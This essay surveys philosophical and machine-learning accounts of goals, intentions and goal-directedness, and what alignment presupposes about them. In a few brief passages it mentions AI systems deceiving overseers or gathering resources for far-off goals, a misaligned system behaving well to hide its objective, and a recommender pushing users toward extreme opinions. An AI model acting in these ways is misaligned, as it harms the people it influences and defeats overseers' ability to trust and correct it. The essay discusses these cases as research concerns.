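# Goals and Intentions in Learning Systems: Whether Intelligence Needs Them, How They Are Inferred, and What Alignment Presupposes

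## Intentionality, intention and goals: the terms and the three claims at issue

People usually explain intelligent behaviour by goals and intentions. They say that a woman crosses the road because she wants to reach the bakery, or that a cat crouches because it is after a bird. People now explain learning systems, whose behaviour comes from data or feedback rather than hand-written rules, in the same way. Such explanations matter most in research on AI alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence act as people want, because most definitions of alignment compare what a system is trying to do with what some person wants done. Philosophers of mind and action studied the underlying concepts long before that research began, and they still disagree about many of them.

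Everyday English blurs the distinctions between four of these notions. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as beliefs and desires are. An intention is what an agent acts to bring about, as opposed to what it merely foresees or causes. A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, towards which a system's behaviour tends. Goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour is organised around reaching some goal.

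### Intentionality and intention

Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as the closest synonym for intentionality and explains the word mostly by examples. His belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary is about a city in Indiana, the blue stripe on his map is about a river, and the needle of his car's petrol gauge is about the petrol in the tank. Intentionality differs from intention, since a person can hold the belief about South Bend without intending to do anything. Intentions have intentionality too, because an intention to finish an article is about finishing the article, but so do hopes, fears and memories.

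The modern use of the word goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has a "direction toward an object". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* separates three theses in his short passage:

- Mental states such as loving, believing and desiring point at things other than themselves.
- The objects of these states have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence". Interpreters differ over the phrase, but part of the puzzle is that a mind can be directed at something that does not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if there is a Caesar, whereas a reader can love Anna Karenina.
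- All mental states have intentionality, and nothing else does.

One objection to the last thesis is that an itch is a mental state but seems to be about nothing. Another is that a petrol gauge is about something but has no mind. The usual reply to the second, as Speaks describes it, is that the gauge has only derived intentionality: its needle is about petrol because people made it and read it that way, and only mental states are about things in their own right. Whichever side is right, carrying information about the world is not enough to make a state an intention. An engineer who found that a signal inside a machine tracked an object's position, much as the needle tracks petrol, would still have to ask whether the machine was trying to do anything with the signal.

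The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) takes three forms of intention as the starting point of the subject. A person can intend to do something in the future (to finish an article by the end of the month), act with a further intention (typing in order to write the opening sentence), or simply do something intentionally (typing these words). One form can occur without another. A person may intend to write a book review but not yet have done anything towards it, or may wave an arm intentionally without having planned to.

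Philosophers have not settled which of these forms explains the others. Donald Davidson, a leading figure in the modern theory of action, changed his mind about it. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) recalled that he had first taken acting with an intention to be basic and had expected intending to be simple to explain afterwards. He found intending the hardest of the three to explain, and came to think that the other two depend on it. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and her followers disagree. They hold that a person who intends to visit the zoo on Thursday is already, in a weak sense, in the process of visiting it, and that there is no need for a separate mental state called an intention.

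### Goals without plans

Having a goal requires less than having an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a 2009 proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues for what they called minimal agency. A minimal agent is a unified thing, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. Bacteria qualify because they regulate their exchanges with their environment in ways that keep them alive. On this account, a bacterium's goal is to continue existing, though it has no plan for doing so and need not represent survival internally.

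A desire, as philosophers usually understand it, is a state with content, meaning that it is a desire for something. A drive can be a simpler mechanism with no content. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that drives can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do, and in those cases the behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer the explanation by desires.

Goal-directedness is a matter of degree. Two animals may both seek food, but one takes nearly every chance to eat while the other wanders past most of them. They have the same goal, but the first is more goal-directed with respect to that goal.

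### The standard theory of agency

Most philosophical discussion of agents starts from a stronger notion of agency than the one that applies to the bacterium. The standard theory defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, and intentional action as action that one can explain by the agent's mental states, such as its goals, beliefs and intentions. A person can accept one of these definitions without the other.

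The outer layer is a conception of action in which being intentional under some description makes an event an action. Suppose a man flips a switch, turning on the light and alerting a burglar. Davidson counts this as one event with three descriptions. The man intentionally flipped the switch and turned on the light, but he did not intentionally alert the burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something he did, because the same event was intentional under the other descriptions.

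The inner layer is a causal theory of what makes the event intentional. In its original form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out, an intentional action has a "primary reason", a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. The pair makes sense of the action from Larry's point of view and also causes it. But Larry might also have wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it, which would make equally good sense of the trip. Davidson argued that causation is needed to distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the reason he merely had. If Larry went for the haircut and not for the soda, only the first pair caused him to go.

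Later versions put an intention between the reason and the movement. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that someone who wants clean teeth, and believes that this requires a dentist, will not go to one until they intend to. The desire is only one of several considerations until an intention settles the matter and controls what the person does next. So in the usual modern statement, a desire for an end and a belief about the means together cause an intention, which causes the movement.

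The desire and belief must cause the action in the right way, and this requirement has given the theory the most trouble. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a second man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy them, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers have proposed repairs, but none has won general agreement. One requires that the intention keep guiding the movement. Another requires that the movement would have changed if the climber had learned that the rope was stuck to his hand.

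Other critics object to the causal element altogether. They hold that giving someone's purpose explains an action by what it was for, and that this kind of explanation does not reduce to causes. A different objection is that the theory is too strict, since bacteria and perhaps much of the animal kingdom would not count as agents. Its defenders can reply that it describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds.

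Whether artificial systems count as agents under the standard theory depends on what it takes to have a belief or desire. Most defenders of the theory are realists, who hold that a system must contain internal states with the right contents, and it is far from obvious that present machines do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds instead that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified if doing so successfully predicts its behavior, and on that view there is no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency excludes artificial systems because it also requires a metabolism that maintains itself.

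### A mouse in a corridor

The remaining terms come from machine learning and decision theory, and an example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) is enough to define them. A mouse starts at the midpoint of a corridor. A block of cheese lies to the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. The mouse then moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

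The mouse is a **learning system** if it acquired this behaviour through experience, for instance over hundreds of earlier trials, rather than from a rule someone built in.

Its **policy** is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Here there are two situations and two actions, so four numbers describe the policy completely:

| | moves left | moves right |
|---|---|---|
| cheese on the left | 0.8 | 0.2 |
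| cheese on the right | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Nothing in the table mentions wanting. A toy with a smell detector and a weighted coin could have the same policy.

A **reward** is a number that the learning process receives after an action. Suppose the mouse is simulated, and its trainer sets the reward to 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. The learning process then adjusts the policy to make moves that led to reward more probable.

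The **training objective** is the score that training as a whole increases or decreases. For the mouse, it could be the average reward per trial, which is 0.8 under the present policy. A training objective need not involve rewards. For a program that learns from labelled examples to predict where the cheese is, the objective is its error rate, which training reduces. The trained system does not have to pursue the objective. The average reward is a figure in the trainer's records, and the mouse will keep turning left and right as before even if nobody computes that figure after training stops.

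A **utility function** is a numerical ranking of outcomes, which states a goal exactly. MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. One can then score any policy by its expected utility, the average over outcomes weighted by their probability. For the 80% mouse this is

0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

A mouse that chose at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 1. The numbers matter only for how they rank policies. With utilities of 10 and 4 instead of +1 and −1, the three mice would score 8.8, 7 and 10, which puts them in the same order.

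Reward and utility are easy to confuse because both can assign a number to an outcome, such as a mouse getting cheese. A reward is an input to training. A utility function is a description that an observer can write even for an animal that nobody trained, or for a system whose trainer rewarded something else. Writing a utility function that values cheese does not establish that the mouse is after cheese.

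### The three claims

With the terms apart, it is possible to state three claims that people often make together and seldom separate:

- Intelligent behaviour requires goals.
- An observer can infer a system's goals and intentions from its actions.
- One can define alignment only for a system that has goals or intentions.

The claim that intelligence requires goals can be weak or strong, depending on what counts as a goal. It is weak if a goal is whatever outcome a system's behaviour tends towards, as with the bacterium. It is strong if a goal has to be a desire with content that helps to cause the behaviour, as on the standard theory, and evidence for the weak claim does not support the strong one. For example, the mouse gets the cheese four times in five, but its competence might come from wanting cheese or from a reflex that turns it towards a smell.

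The claim about inference covers two tasks. The first is to find out whether a system has a goal at all, or how strongly its behaviour suggests one, which MacDermott and colleagues set out to measure. The second is to find out which goal it has, the problem studied in inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who knew the mouse's policy exactly would still face both tasks. The mouse might want cheese and make a mistake one time in five, or it might sometimes prefer to explore the empty end.

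Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the same mouse is after this piece of cheese or any piece, whether it wants to eat now or only to secure the cheese for later, and whether its goal is cheese or an end to hunger. Each further detail yields a slightly different goal, and in general they see no straightforward way to tell such similar goals apart. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well some formal model of an agent fits the system. MacDermott and colleagues also start from how useful a model is for prediction, but they think a system's goal-directedness can be computed once the model is fixed.

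The claim about alignment is that only a system with goals can be aligned or misaligned. This follows if "aligned" means trying to do what a given person wants, because a system without goals isn't trying to do anything. If intelligence requires goals, this restriction excludes no system capable enough to cause concern. If it doesn't, some very capable systems may be neither aligned nor misaligned, and people would have to judge their safety by some other standard.

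Whether an observer can call a system misaligned depends in turn on what the observer can infer about its goals. If the same behaviour fits a welcome goal and an unwelcome one equally well, a system could be misaligned without observation ever revealing it. Rajcic and Søgaard's position would have the stranger consequence that two observers with different formal models could disagree about whether a system has goals at all, and so about whether it can be misaligned, without either being wrong about the system.

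The claim about alignment could be true even if the other two were false. In that case, alignment would make sense only for systems with goals, but intelligence would not require goals and actions would not reveal them. The concept of alignment might then not apply to many capable systems, and nobody could apply it with confidence by watching what a system does.

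## What makes behaviour goal-directed rather than merely regular

Regularity is not enough to make behaviour goal-directed. A clock's hands pass twelve every noon and midnight, while the mouse in the corridor reaches its cheese only four times in five, yet few people would call twelve the clock's goal. Since the 1940s, engineers, philosophers and psychologists have tried to state what else goal-directed behaviour needs. Most of their proposals concern what a system does after a change, such as when its target moves or its usual action stops working.

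### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose by what an object does, regardless of its materials and internal structure. The idea came out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that this device was meant to extrapolate from tracking data where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it.

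Their definition narrows in steps. Behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings. It is active if the object itself supplies the energy, which excludes a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that signals from the goal indicate how much error remains and the object's response reduces it.

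A torpedo that seeks its target fits the whole definition. A clock does not, because its movement has no specific final condition. A gun doesn't either, because people can fire it at random just as well as for a purpose.

Feedback also explained a characteristic failure. A machine that turns too sharply while chasing a moving light overshoots, receives a stronger signal from the other side and overshoots further, until it swings so widely that it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that patients with disease of the cerebellum do much the same when they bring a glass of water to the mouth. The hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. This was the paper's most concrete evidence that one analysis could cover both machines and animals.

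The paper states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also describes fast purposeful movements made without it. A snake striking at a frog moves so quickly that a signal from its eye would probably reach the muscles too late to correct the strike. The snake needs information about the frog before the strike, but none during it. Error correction during a movement therefore can't be what distinguishes purposeful behaviour from other behaviour, unless "feedback" includes any earlier signal from the target.

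Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to almost every step of an argument Rosenblueth and Wiener had co-written. They complained in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he had left little of their paper alone. Some of his objections were to loose wording. If behaviour is change relative to the surroundings, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. If two things are correlated, in the ordinary sense, when they stand in some mutual relationship, then almost any object that comes to rest is correlated with something. For example, a firework that burns its own fuel and lands in a pond is active and reaches a definite spatial relation to the pond.

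Requiring negative feedback would exclude the firework, but it raises a harder problem. Feedback corrects errors, and nothing counts as an error until someone has specified the goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. We naturally call the ship the torpedo's goal because the builders wanted to sink ships, but one could also describe the same steering as keeping a sound centred between two detectors, or as a route to the torpedo's own destruction. The same problem arose over exactly what the mouse in the corridor wanted. Rajcic and Søgaard add that looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty, because a researcher who infers a goal from a network's internal activity must still distinguish it from a more finely specified one.

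Another difficulty, which the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1959, is that the goal may not exist. A cat can wait at an empty mousehole, where there is no mouse to send signals or to be correlated with. The puzzle about Anna Karenina therefore also arises for a theory that was supposed to avoid talk of minds. Taylor himself explained purpose by desires and beliefs, using "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses believed it would hold him even if he had never thought about the chair. This explains the cat's behaviour, since the cat can believe in a mouse that isn't there, but it abandons the attempt to define purpose by outward behaviour alone.

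### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel looked for the mark of goal-directedness in the pattern of behaviour across many runs. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) follows Nagel in naming two features:

- **Persistence** is the tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance.
- **Plasticity** is the tendency to find that trajectory from a variety of starting points.

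The clock fails because if someone pushes its hands forward by ten minutes, it stays ten minutes fast. The firework fails too, because nothing brings it back when a gust of wind blows it off course.

A marble in a bowl, however, has both features. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it returns there after a flick. According to Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Nagel answered that a system is goal-directed only if its internal organisation produces the pattern. In a sound-guided torpedo, for example, several parts act together to turn the rudder when the target ship turns and the angle of its sound changes. The marble has no parts that respond to one another in this way.

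Defenders of what they call field theory use a different criterion. They hold that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger structure that directs it from wherever it is. A sound-guided torpedo moves within the sound field around a ship, and a cell in an embryo may move within a chemical gradient. On this view, goal-directedness doesn't require intentionality, and some supporters accept that it occurs throughout inanimate nature. Both criteria have drawbacks. Nagel's means that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is goal-directed, while field theory makes goals so common that "intelligence requires goals" becomes a very weak claim.

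We can also distinguish the marble from more interesting cases, without opening it up, by choosing a harder disturbance. If a ridge crosses the bowl, the marble comes to rest against it because it does not roll uphill to get around. William James made this point in 1890 by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings drawn to a magnet press against a card placed in their way, whereas Romeo soon finds another route to Juliet when a wall blocks him.

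A **thermostat** does better than the marble by Nagel's standard. It brings a room to 20°C from above or below (given a heater and a cold day), it recovers when someone opens a window, and it does so because a sensor, a switch and a heater respond to one another. It also satisfies the feedback account, and philosophers were using it as an example of purpose as early as 1917. But it copes only with disturbances to the temperature. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the device on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. It cannot adapt, because its wiring works only if the device warms the room, and it has no means of changing that wiring.

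The digger wasp is the standard example of an animal that looks purposeful until someone interferes. In the usual telling, a female *Sphex* wasp digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there while she inspects the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp is supposed to have done this forty times in a row.

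The wasp in the story is persistent. After each disturbance she returns to her trajectory, and she would get the cricket into the burrow if the experimenter stopped. But she makes no use of having just inspected the burrow. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that genuine teleological behaviour has to begin in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances along the way, and end properly, whether through recognised success, persistence that is sensitive to the goal, or coherent abandonment. The wasp compensates well enough, but forty identical inspections are hard to describe as sensitive to the goal.

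Real wasps do not reliably behave as the anecdote describes. In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre and found that the observations had been equivocal from the start, with endless repetition far from standard. Fabre himself saw wasps give up the inspection after a few rounds and drag the prey straight in. The story is therefore more useful for understanding the concept of goal-directed behaviour than as evidence about insects, because it describes a creature that recovers from disturbances and still seems to be running through a routine.

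### Goal-directed action against habit

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) says that goals combine with knowledge about the world to guide behaviour flexibly, and calls this perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. The wasp in the story lacks something close to this. A runner who wants to enter the Boston marathon and learns that the date has changed will book a different train, without having to practise catching it. Psychologists who study animal learning have turned this idea into two experiments, usually with a rat that presses a lever for food.

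The first is outcome devaluation, which changes how much the food is worth to the rat:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter lets the rat eat the pellets and then injects lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few such pairings the rat refuses the pellets.
3. The rat returns to the lever, with the pellet dispenser switched off, and the experimenter counts its presses.

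The dispenser has to be off. If pressing still delivered the sickening pellets, the rat could learn directly that pressing now has a bad result, and any trained reflex would weaken. With no pellets, the rat can press less only if it combines two things it learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are now unpleasant.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran a careful version of this experiment in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, either sucrose or a mixed-composition food, and received the other kind whether or not they pressed. Adams and Dickinson then paired one of the two foods with lithium chloride, which made the rats sick. In the test, rats pressed less if the food paired with sickness was the one they had earned by pressing than if it was the one they had received for free. General queasiness or a dislike of the chamber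 would not explain the difference, because every rat had eaten both foods at the lever and been made sick.

In a study Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 food pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after the food was spoiled, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. The usual interpretation is that pressing began as a goal-directed action and became a **habit**, a response that the sight of the lever triggers regardless of the food's current value. The most practised rats' pressing looked least directed at food, so high skill and reliable success are poor evidence of a goal. The shift has been harder to produce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to create habits through longer training had failed.

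Contingency degradation leaves the food as good as ever and changes what pressing does. Suppose that in any given second a press has a 5% chance of producing a pellet, and that no pellets come otherwise. The experimenter then begins to deliver free pellets in the seconds without a press, also with a 5% chance. Pressing now makes a difference of

0.05 − 0.05 = 0

to the probability of food, where before it made a difference of 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. This is not the same as switching the dispenser off. Food still follows a press as often as before, and a mechanism that simply strengthened whatever came just before food would keep the rat pressing. A rat that is sensitive to what its pressing achieves will slow down.

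Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine treated the two experiments as tests for desire and belief, the pair that the standard theory uses to explain action. If the rat responds to devaluation, its pressing depends on how much it wants the food, and if it responds to degradation, its pressing depends on something like a belief about what pressing causes. This is much more than anyone can show for the thermostat. A realist about belief and desire would still ask for more, because the experiments show which information controls the pressing but not what form it takes in the rat's brain.

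The same contrast exists in machine learning, between model-free and model-based methods. A **model-free** learner keeps a running value for each action and adjusts it after each outcome:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose training has brought the value of pressing to 1 and α is 0.1. Spoiling the food away from the lever does not change this value, because the learner stores a value for pressing but no record of what pressing leads to. In the test with the dispenser off, the value falls to 0.9 after one unrewarded press and to about 0.35 after ten. It falls the same way whichever food the experimenter spoiled, so a purely model-free rat could not have produced Adams and Dickinson's result.

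A **model-based** learner has a world model, information that predicts what follows from each action, and it works out the value when it needs it:

value of pressing = probability of food given a press × present value of food

Under goal-directed control, if the food's value falls from 1 to −1, pressing for it immediately becomes a bad choice. This flexibility requires more computation at the moment of choice. That fits the general view in psychology that habits are automatic and take little effort but are inflexible, while goal-directed control is slow and effortful but adaptable. Animals and people appear to use both, so whether a single system is goal-directed may depend on the action and may change over time.

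Both experiments also require the experimenter to guess the goal well. Spoiling the pellets is informative only if the rat was pressing the lever to get them. A rat that kept pressing after the change might have a habit, or it might have been pressing for some other reason, such as to hear the lever click.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues turned the idea behind these experiments into a formal definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, they describe a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. No agent could stop the water better, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider,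 so it blocks the pipe by accident.

They show how the test works on a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up where it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by arriving on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

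0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. An experimenter can now alter p and q and work out what a mouse that was after the cheese would do:

| | p | q | chance of cheese if it chooses right | chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original setting | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ice usually reverses the choice | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
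| ice makes the choice irrelevant | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A mouse that goes right in the first row and left in the second and third adapts to how its actions affect the world. One that always turned right would do just as well in the first row but fail in the next two. The last row is close to contingency degradation, since the mouse's choice doesn't affect its chances.

To generalise this, Kenton and colleagues divide the variables in a causal model into two layers. Object-level variables describe what happens in a single run, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each of these has a mechanism variable that fixes how it depends on the others. The mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's decision rule, and p and q are the mechanisms behind the position and the cheese. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed and sees whether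 the decision rule changes.

Two further interventions separate what the mouse is after from what it merely uses:

- The experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means.
- The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then stops adapting to the location of the cheese, so its decision rule had been responding for the sake of what the choice brings about.

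The algorithm uses these results to label the choice as a decision and the cheese as a utility, without anyone having to specify either in advance. Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels will be correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent picks the best available policy in every situation. The mouse in the corridor would break that assumption because it often makes mistakes. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also report some that are not there.

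The mouse must be able to find out about each change, so the experimenter keeps the change in place for many runs and measures the behaviour once it has settled. This makes the test more lenient than Adams and Dickinson's. A rat with a pure habit would keep pressing for spoiled food in a brief test but would stop after enough sickening pellets, so by this definition the rat together with its learning process is an agent.

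By the same reasoning, a thermostat on its own is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled the room. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, which is fixed after training and would act the same way even if its actions began to have different effects. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

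Fixed parameters do not settle whether every system is an agent, though. On this account, people count as agents partly because we can tell them, in ordinary language, that the consequences of their actions have changed. A language model can also take in such a description, without any change to its parameters, and an experimenter can then check whether it acts differently.

The definition also helps in practice to separate an influence that a system happens to have from one that it adapts to exert. A system that recommends online content may earn more reward by pushing users towards extreme opinions, since extreme users are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers fit it to records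 of past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and through it the recommender's policy. By their test, the system is then still influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

Kenton and colleagues accept, however, that their labels depend on which variables the researcher includes in the model. If the researcher leaves out the thing an agent ultimately wants, the algorithm labels whatever leads directly to it as utility, so in a model without the cheese, the mouse would appear to want only to stand on the right. The model's level of detail can also change the number of agents. One common learning system, which has a part that acts and a part that predicts rewards, counts as two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model.

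MacDermott and colleagues extend this criticism, pointing out that the algorithm needs someone to mark which variables are mechanisms and that *Discovering Agents* gives no rule for doing so. A researcher can write essentially the same causal model of a mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. Researchers therefore no longer have to label decisions and goals by hand, but they still have to label mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by using ordinary causal models in their own measure of goal-directedness.

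*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, places systems on a continuum from simple dynamical ones to organisms and current AI. It proposes tests that intervene inside a system to distinguish a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about a goal from the mere appearance of a goal. A thermostat's dial stores a target, and turning it from 20°C to 15°C redirects everything the device does. A marble in a bowl has no such part, so changing where it comes to rest requires moving or reshaping the bowl. By this standard, the thermostat has more of a goal than the definition in *Discovering Agents* allows, because a system can store a target without being able to learn a new way of reaching it.

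### Generalisation, far-sightedness and competence

Researchers in AI alignment had a more specific worry, that a capable system might pursue an unwelcome goal, and the features they associate with goal-directedness reflect it. Richard Ngo's 2020 list, for instance, consists of self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions by their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. This is a much stronger notion of goal-directedness than the one Kenton and colleagues use, and a rat that passed the devaluation test would probably not satisfy it.

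Generalisation is the most widely supported feature. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described an agent as goal-directed if there is some goal such that an observer can predict the agent's behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. This extends the idea behind devaluation and degradation from a single change in a laboratory to new situations of any kind. It also explains why engineers might want goal-directed systems, which could solve problems that nobody had prepared them for.

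Far-sightedness, or concern for distant consequences, is used as a criterion for goal-directedness almost entirely in the alignment literature. Psychologists call a lever press goal-directed even when the food arrives within seconds, and Dennett's account of belief and desire gives long horizons no special place. Alignment researchers seem to include far-sightedness because of the danger it brings, since a system has little reason to gather resources or deceive its overseers unless it is pursuing a later outcome. It therefore seems better to treat the length of a system's horizon as a fact about which goals it has, and one that matters a great deal for safety, than as part of what it means to have a goal.

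Competence has two parts, how far a system can get towards its goal and how efficiently it gets there. A weak chess player may be trying to win just as much as a grandmaster, and the difference between them is mostly knowledge of chess. So most accounts require only enough success for the goal to show in behaviour. But on these accounts, efficiency should rise with goal-directedness, because an observer who predicts that a system will take the best route to its goal will be wrong if it takes a slower one. A proposed AI design called a quantilizer challenges that expectation. It picks at random from the top few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best, which is meant to get the job done with fewer harmful side effects. It would be less efficient by design than an ordinary optimiser, but it might reach the goal in most of the same situations.

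High competence can hide a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may behave well when doing so serves that objective. If an experimenter changed the value of the apparent goal, such a system might adjust exactly as an aligned one would.

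## Does intelligence require goals?

The usual argument that intelligence requires goals has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is success at achieving goals.
2. A system can succeed at achieving goals only if it is directed at them.
3. So an intelligent system has goals.

The conclusion that intelligence requires goals follows from a definition of intelligence only if "goal" means the same thing in both. In the definition, a goal can be any outcome someone uses to score a system, but in the conclusion it is usually something the system itself pursues. A system can score well on an outcome it isn't pursuing, as when a dog wins a rosette for standing still but has no interest in rosettes.

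### Intelligence as success

The AI researcher Stuart Russell roughly defines an intelligent entity as one whose choices are "expected to achieve its objectives", judging by the information it has taken in. The 2022 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* attributes much the same view to most people who work on AI alignment.

The word "expected" excludes success that comes from luck. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn. The player wins the note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". After twelve rounds any sensible player has learned to answer "yes", but in the thirteenth the questioner will shoot anyone who does. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer given what the player knows, even though someone who failed to notice the pattern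 might answer "no" and live.

Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula for an agent's universal intelligence, Υ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent's policy, which can depend on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards.
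- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each new observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could work out and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to receive in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
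- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts for 1/1024 as much as one with a 10-bit description.

The formula needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to simplicity as a basis for defining intelligence. Without it, the formula would need some other weighting, which might rank agents differently.

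IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is only one environment and carries little weight. A basic learner that records which action led to the most reward after each observation would score higher, because most environments have some regularity it can use. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment.

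In Legg and Hutter's formula, the goal enters only through the reward. They considered building a goal into each agent, but that would limit the agent to one goal. They also considered explaining the goal in words, but even cats and dogs would not understand the explanation. So, like animal trainers, they let the agent discover the task by finding out what earns a reward.

### Definitions without a goal of the system's own

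Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent, in an abstract sense, without having any objective. They set this case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would make no practical difference. That is a good reason to leave it out of a measure of intelligence. But it shows only that we can't detect intelligence in an agent without goals, which doesn't establish that intelligence requires them.

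*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence in terms of learning rather than achievement. Intelligence, on this definition, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after accounting for what it already knew, how much it practiced and how far the test differed from the practice. Playing chess well is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because people have to learn chess using abilities that also apply to other tasks. It is poor evidence in a machine, because designers can produce the same skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice.

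In Chollet's formal model, an "intelligent system" produces "skill programs", and each task has a scoring function that rates a program's responses. A procedure that trains neural networks to play video games would be an intelligent system, and the trained network for one game would be a skill program. Kenton and colleagues made nearly the same distinction, counting a learning process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces.

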